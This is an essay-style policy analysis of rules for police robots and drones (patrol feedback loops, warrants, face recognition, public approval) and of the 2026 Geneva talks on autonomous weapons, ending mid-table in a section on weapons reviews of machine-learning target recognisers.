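Drivers can't safely ignore a robot that directs traffic, but the Hangzhou robots only repeat what the lights show. If the lights fail, an officer should take over, because a robot that chooses who goes first is exercising a new power.

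When a drone is sent first to a call, its operator sees only what the camera shows. A drone above a quiet house can't rule out an injured person inside, so a person should still decide whether to close the call. That person need not be a police officer. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that mental health workers could watch the live video and decide whether to send an ambulance, an outreach worker or nobody.

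A city that uses patrol robots has to decide how much of its law it wants to enforce. Legislators wrote many minor offences into law without expecting police to catch every case. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a city might want perfect enforcement against lorries that block bus lanes but not against jaywalkers. The council should therefore list the offences a robot may look for. The Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) describes two robots that patrol and detect traffic violations, and calls them auxiliary police, which makes such a list more necessary.

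A robot that records faces at a protest can deter people from attending, even if it never speaks to them. Robots can also block the crowd's way, and a line of the 98-kilogram Hangzhou model across a street could trap people in a crush. Robots at protests should stay out of the crowd's path, and they should not keep pictures that identify people unless an officer marks a specific act of violence.

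Stops need the strictest rule. Authorities in Shenzhen plan to have robots assist with drunk-driving checks and collect evidence, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang*. A robot that holds out a breath tester does little harm if an officer has already decided to make the stop. But under American law, an officer making a stop needs specific facts that justify suspicion, and an unexplained alert from a network is a poor substitute. A stop can also begin with words, because courts may treat someone who obeys a show of police authority as seized. A robot should therefore never tell a particular person to stay where they are unless an officer has ordered it to.

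The Massachusetts Legislature's bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), would go further. Its ban on physically restraining people with robots would also apply to police. Its emergency exception is narrower than the law firm Mintz's summary suggests. The exception would let police use an armed robot to destroy property when there is an imminent threat to life, so it apparently wouldn't let them use a bomb or tear gas against a person.

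### How patrol records reinforce themselves

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but past patrols recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. A robot always goes to the district with more recorded incidents, and it records one incident per visit. After 100 visits, all to the first district, the records show 160 incidents there and 40 in the second. The first district's share has risen from 60 to 80 per cent, although crime hasn't changed. After 1,000 visits, its share is 96 per cent.

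Reports from residents slow this down. If each district's residents also report one incident for every visit the robot makes, the records after 100 visits show 260 incidents in the first district and 140 in the second. The first district's share is then 65 per cent, which is still wrong and still rising.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed a milder rule in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), under which a district's chance of a visit equals its share of the records. They modelled the records as an urn of balls, with a different colour for each district. Drawing a ball selects the district to visit, and finding a crime there adds another ball of the same colour.

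If the districts have equal crime, the share then drifts and settles at a random level, usually near its starting point, rather than climbing steadily. If the first district starts with 60 recorded incidents and the second with 40, the first district's share would most likely settle between 50 and 69 per cent. More patrols don't reveal that crime is equal, because the system's own patrol decisions determine which incidents it records.

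Small differences in crime between districts lead to much larger differences in patrols. If a visit finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, the district with more drug use should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols but ended up with all of them.

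*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols using real crime records from Baltimore. It compared PredPol, a crime-prediction method, with two versions of traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. Both versions of hot-spot policing were prone to feedback, as was PredPol. PredPol detected the largest share of crime in seven of eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five.

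Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster and might be worse in the long run. But on one measure of racial bias, a hot-spot method that used only the past month's data worsened fastest in five settings. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities. A police force therefore can't assume it knows which district its own records are biased towards.

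### Corrections and their limits

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records in proportion to patrols. If a robot makes 90 visits to one district and 10 to another, and finds one incident on every visit, the software ignores 90 per cent of the incidents from the first district and 10 per cent of those from the second, leaving nine from each. Dividing incidents by visits gives the same answer without discarding data. In the Oakland simulation, discarding records this way brought patrols close to the true crime rates.

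If the robot always goes to the first district, the software will ignore everything it finds there and learn nothing about the second, so the records will stay at 60 and 40. Some visits must be random, as with the rail yard's two gates. If a coin toss decides one visit in five, each district gets at least about ten of every 100 visits. But if the robot finds something on only one visit in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that it will find nothing in ten visits. Police should therefore pool several months of random visits before they change the routes.

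The correction also does not change what counts as an incident. If officers recorded loitering in one district and ignored it in the other, the difference remains after dividing by visits. Ensign and colleagues assume that recorded crime follows true crime and warn that their solution may fail if it does not.

Using only victims' reports instead would give the least help to victims who distrust the police and so rarely report crime. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which districts where victims rarely reported crime got too few predicted hot spots, whatever their real crime rate.

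It seems best for people to set and publish the robot's routes, include a fixed share of random visits, and use the robot's own findings only after correcting them. Offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, shouldn't influence the routes at all.

### Warrants and face recognition

A robot's sensors can bypass limits that apply to an officer on foot. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had needed a warrant to scan a home from the street with a heat camera, because the scan was a search. Some patrol robots carry heat cameras as standard equipment. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police for using aerial photographs to track people's movements across the city without a warrant.

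H.5444 would require police to get a warrant before using a robot to enter property, or to watch or track a person, wherever an officer would need a warrant to do the same. However, the clause covers only robots that carry a weapon or a disrupter, a device for disabling bombs. It does not cover robots that carry only cameras, although the constitution still applies to their use. An earlier version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *House Docket, No. 960* (2025), covered any robotic device and is the better model.

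Even that version isn't quite enough, because it treats the robot like an officer. An officer can follow one person down a public street without a warrant, but a fleet of robots can follow everyone and store the recordings. The law should also require a warrant when police combine recordings to reconstruct someone's movements.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has barred police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in a listed crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it first. In an emergency, police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. They may not make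 a decision that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone.

Searching faces that a robot recorded a day earlier doesn't count as live recognition. From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will require approval within 48 hours for such a search for a suspect, except for the first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the crime. This is looser than Article 5's rules for live recognition, so police have a reason to record first and search later. Article 5 also bans predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality. It doesn't seem to cover predictions about places, so it doesn't limit the feedback between patrols and records.

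> Police need a warrant to use a robot, armed or unarmed, wherever an officer would need one. They also need a warrant to see or hear inside a home with a robot, or to combine recordings that show a person's movements over more than 24 hours. Robots on patrol must not identify faces, but a judge may approve a face search for one named person, live or in recordings, for up to 48 hours. An officer must confirm the person's identity by other means before stopping them.

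The clause needs an emergency exception for people in immediate danger. Its time limits are a matter of judgement.

### Keeping and reusing recordings

Deleting recordings quickly limits the damage from every other failure, because nobody can misuse a deleted recording. EU law on police data requires time limits for deletion or regular reviews but doesn't set a number of days. A traffic robot needs only a few minutes of footage to support three reminders. But deleting too quickly can hurt people whom the robot injures or wrongly reports, because they need the evidence. An independent custodian can keep the safety log for a year, provided that police can't search it for suspects.

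Training creates a second reason to keep recordings. Hangzhou's developers collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data at 28 junctions. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025) says an earlier robot's model improves through continuous learning at real junctions. People who cross the road there may therefore help to train a product that its maker can sell to other cities. Deleting their pictures afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

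A complete ban on reusing recordings for training would also be a mistake, because a robot that never trains on real streets may fail to recognise somebody in a wheelchair. Reviewers can check whether staged scenes would be enough, whether blurred faces would work as well, and whether the recordings come mostly from one district.

> Police must delete robot recordings within 72 hours unless an officer documents why a specific one is needed for an investigation, complaint or injury claim. Neither the police nor the robot's maker may use street recordings for training until an independent reviewer has approved the purpose, the selection and the removal of faces and number plates. The approval must be published and name the policies to be trained. Recordings of protests, places of worship or places of medical treatment may not be used.

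### Public approval and use reports

California's AB 481, the law that led San Francisco to debate armed robots, covers "military equipment". According to the California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024), the equipment need not come from the military or resemble what the military uses.

California's *Government Code Section 7070* and the sections that follow it require police to publish proposed rules at least 30 days before a public hearing. The elected body that oversees the police must then approve the rules by ordinance at an open meeting. Police need this approval before they seek funds for the equipment, borrow it, buy it or use it in a new way. The body must find that no reasonable alternative would protect officers and civilians equally well, that the rules safeguard the public's rights, that any purchase is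 cost-effective, and that past use followed the rules or police corrected the breaches.

Every year, police must report how and why they used each type of equipment, along with complaints, violations and costs. They must hold a public meeting within 30 days, and the elected body must vote on renewal.

The law has gaps when applied to learning robots. It covers "unmanned, remotely piloted" vehicles, but self-driving robots like Hangzhou's are arguably not remotely piloted. It also excludes general equipment that a federal defence agency doesn't control. And it defines a type by the manufacturer's model number, so a software update that adds face recognition doesn't create a new type, though the update should still need approval if it leads police to use the robot in a new way. Cities can close these gaps because the law lets them add their own requirements.

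Compliance with AB 481 is poor. For *California law enforcement agency compliance with AB 481*, Lindsay-Poland and Tu (2026) checked the websites of all 58 county sheriffs and the 50 largest city police departments for the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker advocacy group. Only seven sheriffs and 16 police departments, 21 per cent of the total, had posted both their rules and every annual report since 2022. (A footnote names nine sheriffs, but the memo elsewhere lists two of them as lacking a 2022 report.) Some "annual reports" were only inventories. An agency might have written a report without posting it, but that also breaks the law.

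The Los Angeles City Controller's *Audit* found that the city's police failed to give details of when, why and how they used the equipment. The next annual report also fell short, according to the Davis Vanguard. Approval can be weak even where police file everything. The American Friends Service Committee (2025) noted that some elected bodies "rubber stamped" the rules and reports without comment.

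H.5444 would instead require police to report every use to the state each quarter, including the date, target, purpose and any warrant, and the state would publish the information once a year. Like the warrant clause, this requirement applies only to robots with a weapon or disrupter. The bill's stronger provision would let anyone harmed by a violation sue and recover legal fees. AB 481 has no such provision and sets no fine for a missing report.

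> Police may not buy, borrow or test a robot until the elected council has approved its tasks, districts, sensors and recognition software in a public vote, held at least 30 days after the proposal is published. Any addition, including one made by a software update, needs a new vote. Each quarter, police must publish for every district the robot's hours, its alerts, the share of alerts that officers confirmed, the stops that followed, and all complaints and face searches. If a report is 30 days late, approval lapses for everything except bomb disposal and rescue until police publish it.

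The automatic lapse matters most, because it doesn't depend on a council's willingness to confront its own police.

### Do the benefits justify the costs?

The best figures come from sending drones to emergency calls, which police in Chula Vista, California, have done since 2018. According to the department's records, which Isaacs and colleagues cite, drones reached life-threatening calls in 3.9 minutes on average, compared with 6.3 for ground units. For less urgent calls, the averages were 6.2 and 10.5 minutes. Operators closed nearly a quarter of cases without sending officers. In one case, an operator saw that a man's reported gun was a lighter and told the officers who were on their way.

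The department reported these numbers itself, and its drones may have flown to calls that were easier to reach. A drone that arrives early also can't treat a wound. Still, each flight has a definite purpose because somebody asked for help, and the recording can stop when the flight ends. If filming along the way is banned, the benefits probably outweigh the loss of privacy.

The case for general patrol is much weaker. Knightscope claimed that its robots in Huntington Park, California, cut crime reports by 46 per cent and raised arrests by 27 per cent. But crime might have fallen anyway, and the police chief conceded that there were few examples of arrests made because of the robot. Isaacs and colleagues call for independent assessment. A patrol robot records everyone it passes, so unproven benefits aren't enough to justify it.

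SUPCON says Hangzhou's robots helped cut monthly cases of riding without a helmet and crossing stop lines by more than 40 per cent, but Reuters could not verify this and the traffic police did not comment. The number of warnings doesn't show whether violations fell. The total rose from about 25,000 in late June to 170,000 in August, much faster than in the first two months, perhaps because the robots worked longer hours. Riders may also behave well only while a robot is watching.

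A city could find out by choosing 30 similar junctions and placing robots at 15 of them, picked at random. It should count violations at all 30 with the same fixed cameras, and keep counting for a month after the robots leave. If cheap loudspeakers on poles at some of the other junctions work equally well, the city doesn't need the robots.

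## Drawing the line for autonomous weapons

Police may use lethal force only to protect life. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are asleep or driving a lorry, so rules for police robots can't simply be copied for the battlefield. Humanitarian law limits whom and what soldiers may attack, and how much harm they may do to everyone else. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need further rules.

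### What an attacker must already do

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest version of the existing rules. The United States, Israel and Turkey never joined it, but most governments accept that its basic rules on attacks bind every country as customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a civilian bus qualifies by its use, and only while it carries troops. Soldiers must also spare enemies who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and commanders may not order that there be no survivors.

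Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for this comparison. A commander might accept some risk to a nearby farmhouse to destroy a radar that guides missiles, but not to destroy a parked lorry.

The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or that the harm would be excessive.

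People must carry out these duties, and an autonomous weapon affects when they can do so. Anews explains that whoever activates the weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. Suppose a commander sends a drone at noon to attack armoured vehicles in a valley over the next three hours. There are no civilians in the valley at noon, but at two o'clock a column of refugees stops beside a tank. The drone may recognise the tank perfectly, but attacking it could now be disproportionate, and the commander doesn't know the attack is about to happen.

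### Forbidding some weapons and restricting the rest

Most proposals for new rules would forbid some autonomous weapons and restrict how armies use the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, has one of the most detailed proposals. It would forbid weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and weapons that target people. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also wants armies to keep these weapons away from civilians and ensure that someone can supervise them and switch them off in time.

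The ban on targeting people rests on what an autonomous weapon would have to recognise, such as whether a kneeling soldier who has dropped a rifle is surrendering or reloading. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it is hard to envisage realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons, and that police could use them, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort.

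Its proposed clause covers any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. It also covers weapons whose target profile represents a person in some other way. That presumably includes a drone that looks for rifles, because a moving rifle is being carried by someone. A drone that attacks tanks would remain lawful even though it kills the crew. Treating tanks differently makes sense because civilians rarely drive them, and a tank is much easier to recognise than an intention to surrender.

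For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude targets whose status can change, such as a bus that is carrying troops when a drone is launched but may not be when it strikes. The restriction has a real military disadvantage, since autonomous weapons could no longer attack a bridge or a commandeered lorry, though soldiers could still attack those with weapons they aim themselves.

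Limits on area, duration and number of attacks reduce harm in different ways. Suppose a drone hunts mobile missile launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher. If there are four lorries per square kilometre, a search area of 100 square kilometres contains 400 lorries, and the drone will mistake about four of them for launchers. An area of four square kilometres contains 16 lorries, and the chance of even one mistake is about 15 per cent. A longer flight raises the risk because more lorries drive into the area. With a cap of one attack, the drone can destroy at most one lorry, even if its recogniser is ten times worse than the tests suggested. An army that distrusts its error estimates should therefore value the cap most.

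### The text of 4 September 2026

Governments have discussed such rules mainly in the Geneva expert group, which covers autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The group spent 30 days of formal meetings over three years on a shared draft. It adopted its final report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) in the early hours of 5 September 2026, though the official date is 4 September.

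The report isn't binding. It contains "elements of an instrument", which could become a treaty or a political declaration, or may never be adopted. According to a commentary in Articles of War, a blog of the US military academy at West Point, the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. That is largely true of the prohibitions, but less so of the definition and the measures for human control.

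The 18 December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined an autonomous weapon by what it can do. The definition described a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It included weapons used only to injure people or damage objects, and weapons whose target parameters a person had set.

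Hours before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how to read the final version. According to the software-generated United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, and that neither the weapon's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals to use either as a test but had not adopted them. On this reading, a weapon with an automatic mode seems to count even while its crew approves every shot. A maker therefore couldn't avoid the definition just by adding an approval button, though that would get around Atlanta's police bill. It is less clear whether a weapon counts if the maker has locked the automatic mode and only a software update can unlock it.

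The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group picked by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have located, and not a class such as "tanks" from which the weapon selects its own targets. The definition covers a weapon that selects targets from a class, but apparently not one sent against a particular formation.

The prohibitions apply to the use of weapons. The December draft forbade using weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with humanitarian law. It also forbade attacks on civilians and any use of an autonomous weapon whose effects people could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text still restricts systems that can't comply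 with the law.

A ban on weapons that can't be used lawfully, which the UN General Assembly reaffirmed in December 2025, is somewhat circular, because a government that wants a weapon will conclude that using it is lawful. The requirement to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects is more useful, since testers can produce evidence about whether a weapon meets it.

The December draft also had a rule against states making, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't comply with the law, except in the smallest numbers needed for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair dropped this rule on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Human Rights Watch says the final version doesn't refer to design or development.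 As with police robots, a rule that covers only use lets the owner keep a forbidden weapon in storage.

### Human judgement and control

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. The weapon must be under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations. People must be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks. They must be able to deactivate it in time, or it must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

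In the final week the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", and he and Turkey's delegate later used the new order when describing the agreed text. Israel supported the change because the original order could suggest that somebody has to supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it might be read as something a machine does to itself. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, records these positions.

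A more important disagreement was about what people must still be able to do after launch. The chair's proposal allowed direct or indirect control, as long as people determined from the expected effects that the attack would comply with humanitarian law. Norway feared that a single determination before activation would then be enough, although the duty to take constant care may require a new one when circumstances change. Like Ireland, it wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates. Singapore had already objected to Ireland's wording, arguing that nobody can intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when the threat arrives within seconds.

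Norway answered this well by saying that people don't need constant control, but must be able to act on any judgement the law requires of them. In the valley, the commander needs a way to learn about the refugees and call off the drone, or the flight must be short enough that the noon judgement still holds. The ICRC similarly told the group that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require control over its effects in a particular attack.

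The delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details could vary. Canada and Israel regarded them as possible tools. Norway praised the chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may be good diplomacy, but the wording is of little use to an inspector, because a state that sets no time limit on a weapon could argue that it hasn't departed from the text.

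The number of attacks had been one of the listed limits, but the chair's proposal for the final week omitted it. The ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others asked him to put it back. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" includes it, but wanted the guidance to be concrete. A national rule should expressly cap the number of attacks, because a cap is the only one of these limits that works regardless of the error rate.

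Human Rights Watch also regrets that the adopted text no longer mentions ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that it refers only to humanitarian law instead of all international law. The narrower legal reference may matter less than it seems, because the chair described the report's standard as "international law applicable in armed conflict" when he presented it, and Norway had understood a similar American phrase to include human rights law where that applies in war.

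### Learning during a mission

Mission parameters are the limits people set for one operation, such as target types, area, duration and number of attacks. In the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not "significantly" modify these parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

The ban on self-made changes survived in some form until at least a few hours before the adoption, but its wording changed along the way:

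| Date | The clause on mission parameters |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | The system can't significantly modify them without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning |
| 1 September 2026 | Human Rights Watch summarises the draft: only a human can change the target and mission parameters |
| Debate in the final week | Israel quotes an exception for changes "executed or authorized by a human" |
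| 3 September 2026 | The chair replaces terms such as "substantially" with "material" throughout the text |
| 4 September 2026, before adoption | Turkey puts on record that the clause allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier |

The summary of 1 September comes from Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Israel's objection, the chair's explanation and Turkey's reading don't mention machine learning, so they don't show whether the words "including through real-time machine learning" are still in the clause. The wording can be checked in the final report. A general ban on changes made by the system would cover learning, but the explicit words would make it harder for an army to argue that learning isn't a modification.

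The word "significantly" would have permitted large changes made in small steps. For example, if a drone may extend its search area by 5 per cent whenever it finds no targets, its operators might consider each extension insignificant, yet the area would nearly double after 14 of them. To prevent this, a rule has to compare the drone's current limits with those that people originally set, not with its previous ones.

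"Material" seems a better word, since lawyers usually call a change material if it matters to the outcome, however small the change. Lowering the threshold score for recognising a tank from 0.95 to 0.93 is a small change, but it is clearly material if it doubles the number of tractors the drone attacks.

Israel wanted to replace the exception for authorised changes with a ban on changes that would violate humanitarian law. It argued that a system may lawfully update itself within constraints that people set beforehand, without anyone being involved in real time. That is reasonable for a warship whose defended zone has to move with the ship. But Israel's proposal would also let a drone add any type of target that was lawful to attack, and people might find out only after a strike that the type it added wasn't.

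Whichever adverb the clause uses, it has another weakness, because a mission parameter can stay the same while the recogniser's interpretation of it changes. For example, a drone ordered to attack "armoured vehicles" could learn in flight to include armoured ambulances, and its list of target types would still contain only "armoured vehicles". A parameter in words restricts a learning weapon only if the policy that applies those words is frozen, along with any memory that can alter its choices.

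People could also authorise too much in advance. An order to attack "any vehicle type that fires on our troops" arguably authorises whatever the drone later learns, although nobody has considered the individual types. A national rule could address both problems:

From activation until the end of the mission, nothing a weapon senses or does may change the kinds of object it treats as targets or how closely an object must match them. Only a person in the chain of command may change the target types, area, duration or number of attacks, and that person must specify each new value. The weapon may adapt its navigation and its resistance to jamming, as long as it stays within the area people have set.

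A drone that can't learn during a mission is at a military disadvantage. If the enemy paints its tanks in a new pattern, the drone may keep failing to recognize them until it returns and its operators install a new version. Armies can reduce the delay with quicker retraining and reviews between missions, but they can't remove it completely.

### Four test cases

The table assumes that the weapons work as intended. It follows the chair's reading of the definition and the substance of the drafts where those explain the adopted text.

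| Weapon | Is it an autonomous weapon? | Under the Geneva text | Under the Red Cross position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence system with an automatic mode | Yes | Allowed, with limits | Allowed, with limits |
| Loitering drone that hunts radars | Yes, if it chooses among radars | Allowed if its effects can be anticipated and limited | Allowed against military radars only |
| Drone that finishes an attack after losing its link | Probably not, if an operator picked the target and the drone can't switch | General humanitarian law applies | General humanitarian law applies |
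| Drone that learns new target types in flight | Yes | Probably forbidden unless a person authorises the change | Forbidden as unpredictable |

If a radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away flying at 800 metres per second, the missile arrives in 25 seconds. Requiring a person to approve each shot adds little protection with so little time. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew fired. It makes more sense to switch on the automatic mode only when people expect an attack, exclude known flight paths, and restrict targets to objects that move like missiles. Missile-defence systems fit the two-part structure well because their targets are military and their operators are present.

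Radar-hunting drones are a harder case. TRENDS's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* describes Israel's Harop, which can search an area for radar signals, choose an emitter and attack it without exact intelligence beforehand. An air-defence radar is military by nature, but airports and ships use radars too, so the drone needs a list of permitted signals. The signal also doesn't show who is nearby, so proportionality depends on what people knew about the area at launch, and that knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the drone flies. Using the drone could therefore be lawful for 20 minutes over a desert but not for six hours over a town.

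The third drone's operator picks a tank on the screen. Jamming then cuts the link, and the drone's recogniser follows the tank until impact. Because a person has chosen the target, the drone seems to fall outside the definition. But if it can pick another vehicle when the tank disappears behind a barn, it falls inside the definition. At 100 kilometres an hour, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds, during which nobody can call off the attack if civilians appear. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, so this alone doesn't make the drone unlawful. The drone should break off if it loses sight of the tank, and operators should not start the attack from so far away that the scene could change before impact.

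The drone that learns new target types fails because it alters its own mission parameters and because nobody can anticipate the effects of attacks on targets that nobody chose. The objection mostly disappears if the drone only suggests a new type and waits for a person to approve it, provided that the communications link works and the person has time to review the suggestion. Turkey understands the clause to permit autonomous "self-protection", a reading that needs care. A drone can dodge a missile without adding targets, but if it shoots back at whatever fires on it, it acquires targets that nobody listed.

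### What the governments wanted

Russia sees no need for new rules. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records its delegate saying, at a preparatory meeting after the adoption, that existing law fully applies and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. They may well do so in some uses, since a drone that reliably recognises tanks can be more precise than artillery. But this is a weak argument against restrictions, because a rule confining that drone to tanks would reduce that benefit very little.

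The United States accepted the combination of prohibitions and restrictions. Its stated concern was that, because countries have joined different treaties, the text must not present a rule as law for all of them when it binds only some. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* notes that in June 2025 Britain conceded an American point that humanitarian law doesn't itself require human control, but replied that complying with the law is impossible without such control. The United States also opposed a binding agreement in November 2026, the Swiss broadcaster RTS reported. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives a simpler reason, that the leading developers of such weapons want fewer restrictions.

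Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no obligations and is not a step towards a treaty. It hasn't joined Additional Protocol I and doesn't want to accept the protocol's rules indirectly. It also makes and exports armed drones, and it stated for the record that the text must not limit legitimate research and industry or require anyone to share source code or training data.

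Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol. It argued that technology is advancing too quickly for more discussion, and that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but still considered the result a solid basis for a treaty.

Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed starting negotiations. Brazil's ambassador said they shared a sense of urgency because technology moves faster than diplomacy. Panama had stressed that without human control it is hard to determine who is responsible for a war crime. Ireland and New Zealand worried that a weapon might not act in accordance with a legal determination. Belgium saw the September text as a foundation to build on, but Belgium, Austria and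 Brazil all regretted the removal of the paragraph on manufacture.

These seven states had many supporters. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the convention. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, including 70 parties. That is about 55 per cent of the parties, but under a consensus rule a majority cannot overrule the states that object. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) had reported that only 40 countries had called for new law, and that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking negotiations.

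### The result of 21 November 2026

The convention's five-yearly review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on Saturday the 21st. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, before armies come to depend on these weapons. The parties instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

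In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's Swiss president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He expects the work to clarify which weapons humanitarian law can prohibit and which it can only regulate, so the two-part structure of prohibition and regulation remains, at least as a way of organising the talks.

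The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions seem fair. The previous review conference had produced only ten days of further discussion, while this one gave the group a document to write and a date. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and the states that opposed one in November can do so again in 2028. The ICRC also pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October.

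Those states could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No single country could then block it, and it could include the ban on targeting people that the Geneva text lacks. Russia and the United States have stayed out of both those treaties and would probably stay out of this one too. It would still bind the countries that join, including any that make parts for autonomous weapons or buy the weapons, but not two of the armies most likely to use them.

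## Reviewing and testing a weapon that uses machine learning

Armies are adopting weapons that use machine learning to recognise targets while the Geneva expert group is still writing its instrument, so each army has to decide for itself whether its soldiers may lawfully use these weapons. For example, if a defence ministry wants to buy a drone that searches an area for military vehicles and attacks them without an operator's approval, a ministry lawyer has to review the drone before the army adopts it.

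### The legal question

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use "in some or all circumstances". Lawyers call this a weapons review. The article doesn't bind states outside the protocol, but some of them review weapons anyway. According to a United Nations transcript, Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva group that several of these states have effective procedures, while some parties to the protocol have none.

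This drone passes the first checks easily, because no treaty bans it by name and its explosive charge causes no unusual suffering. It is harder to determine whether soldiers can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects. With a rifle, that depends mostly on the person aiming, so a reviewer can approve the rifle and leave its proper use to training. The drone's recogniser does part of the aiming, so the legal review must also consider the recogniser's error rate.

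The reviewer also has to decide what belongs to the weapon. The Geneva definition includes any technological components "operating together" with the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network a sensor may spot a target, a computer may confirm it and another machine may fire, in combinations that change from attack to attack. Equipment that nobody regards as a weapon might then need an Article 36 review. Earlier drafts of the definition required the parts to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data a missile battery does not need.

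A workable rule is to include in the review anything whose failure could change which object the drone attacks. This covers the headquarters software that supplies target lists, but not the weather station.

### One recogniser in two places

Suppose the recogniser attacks 90 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and 2 per cent of the civilian ones. The maker tested it on equal numbers of each. The army wants to use it in two areas:

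| Setting | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles |
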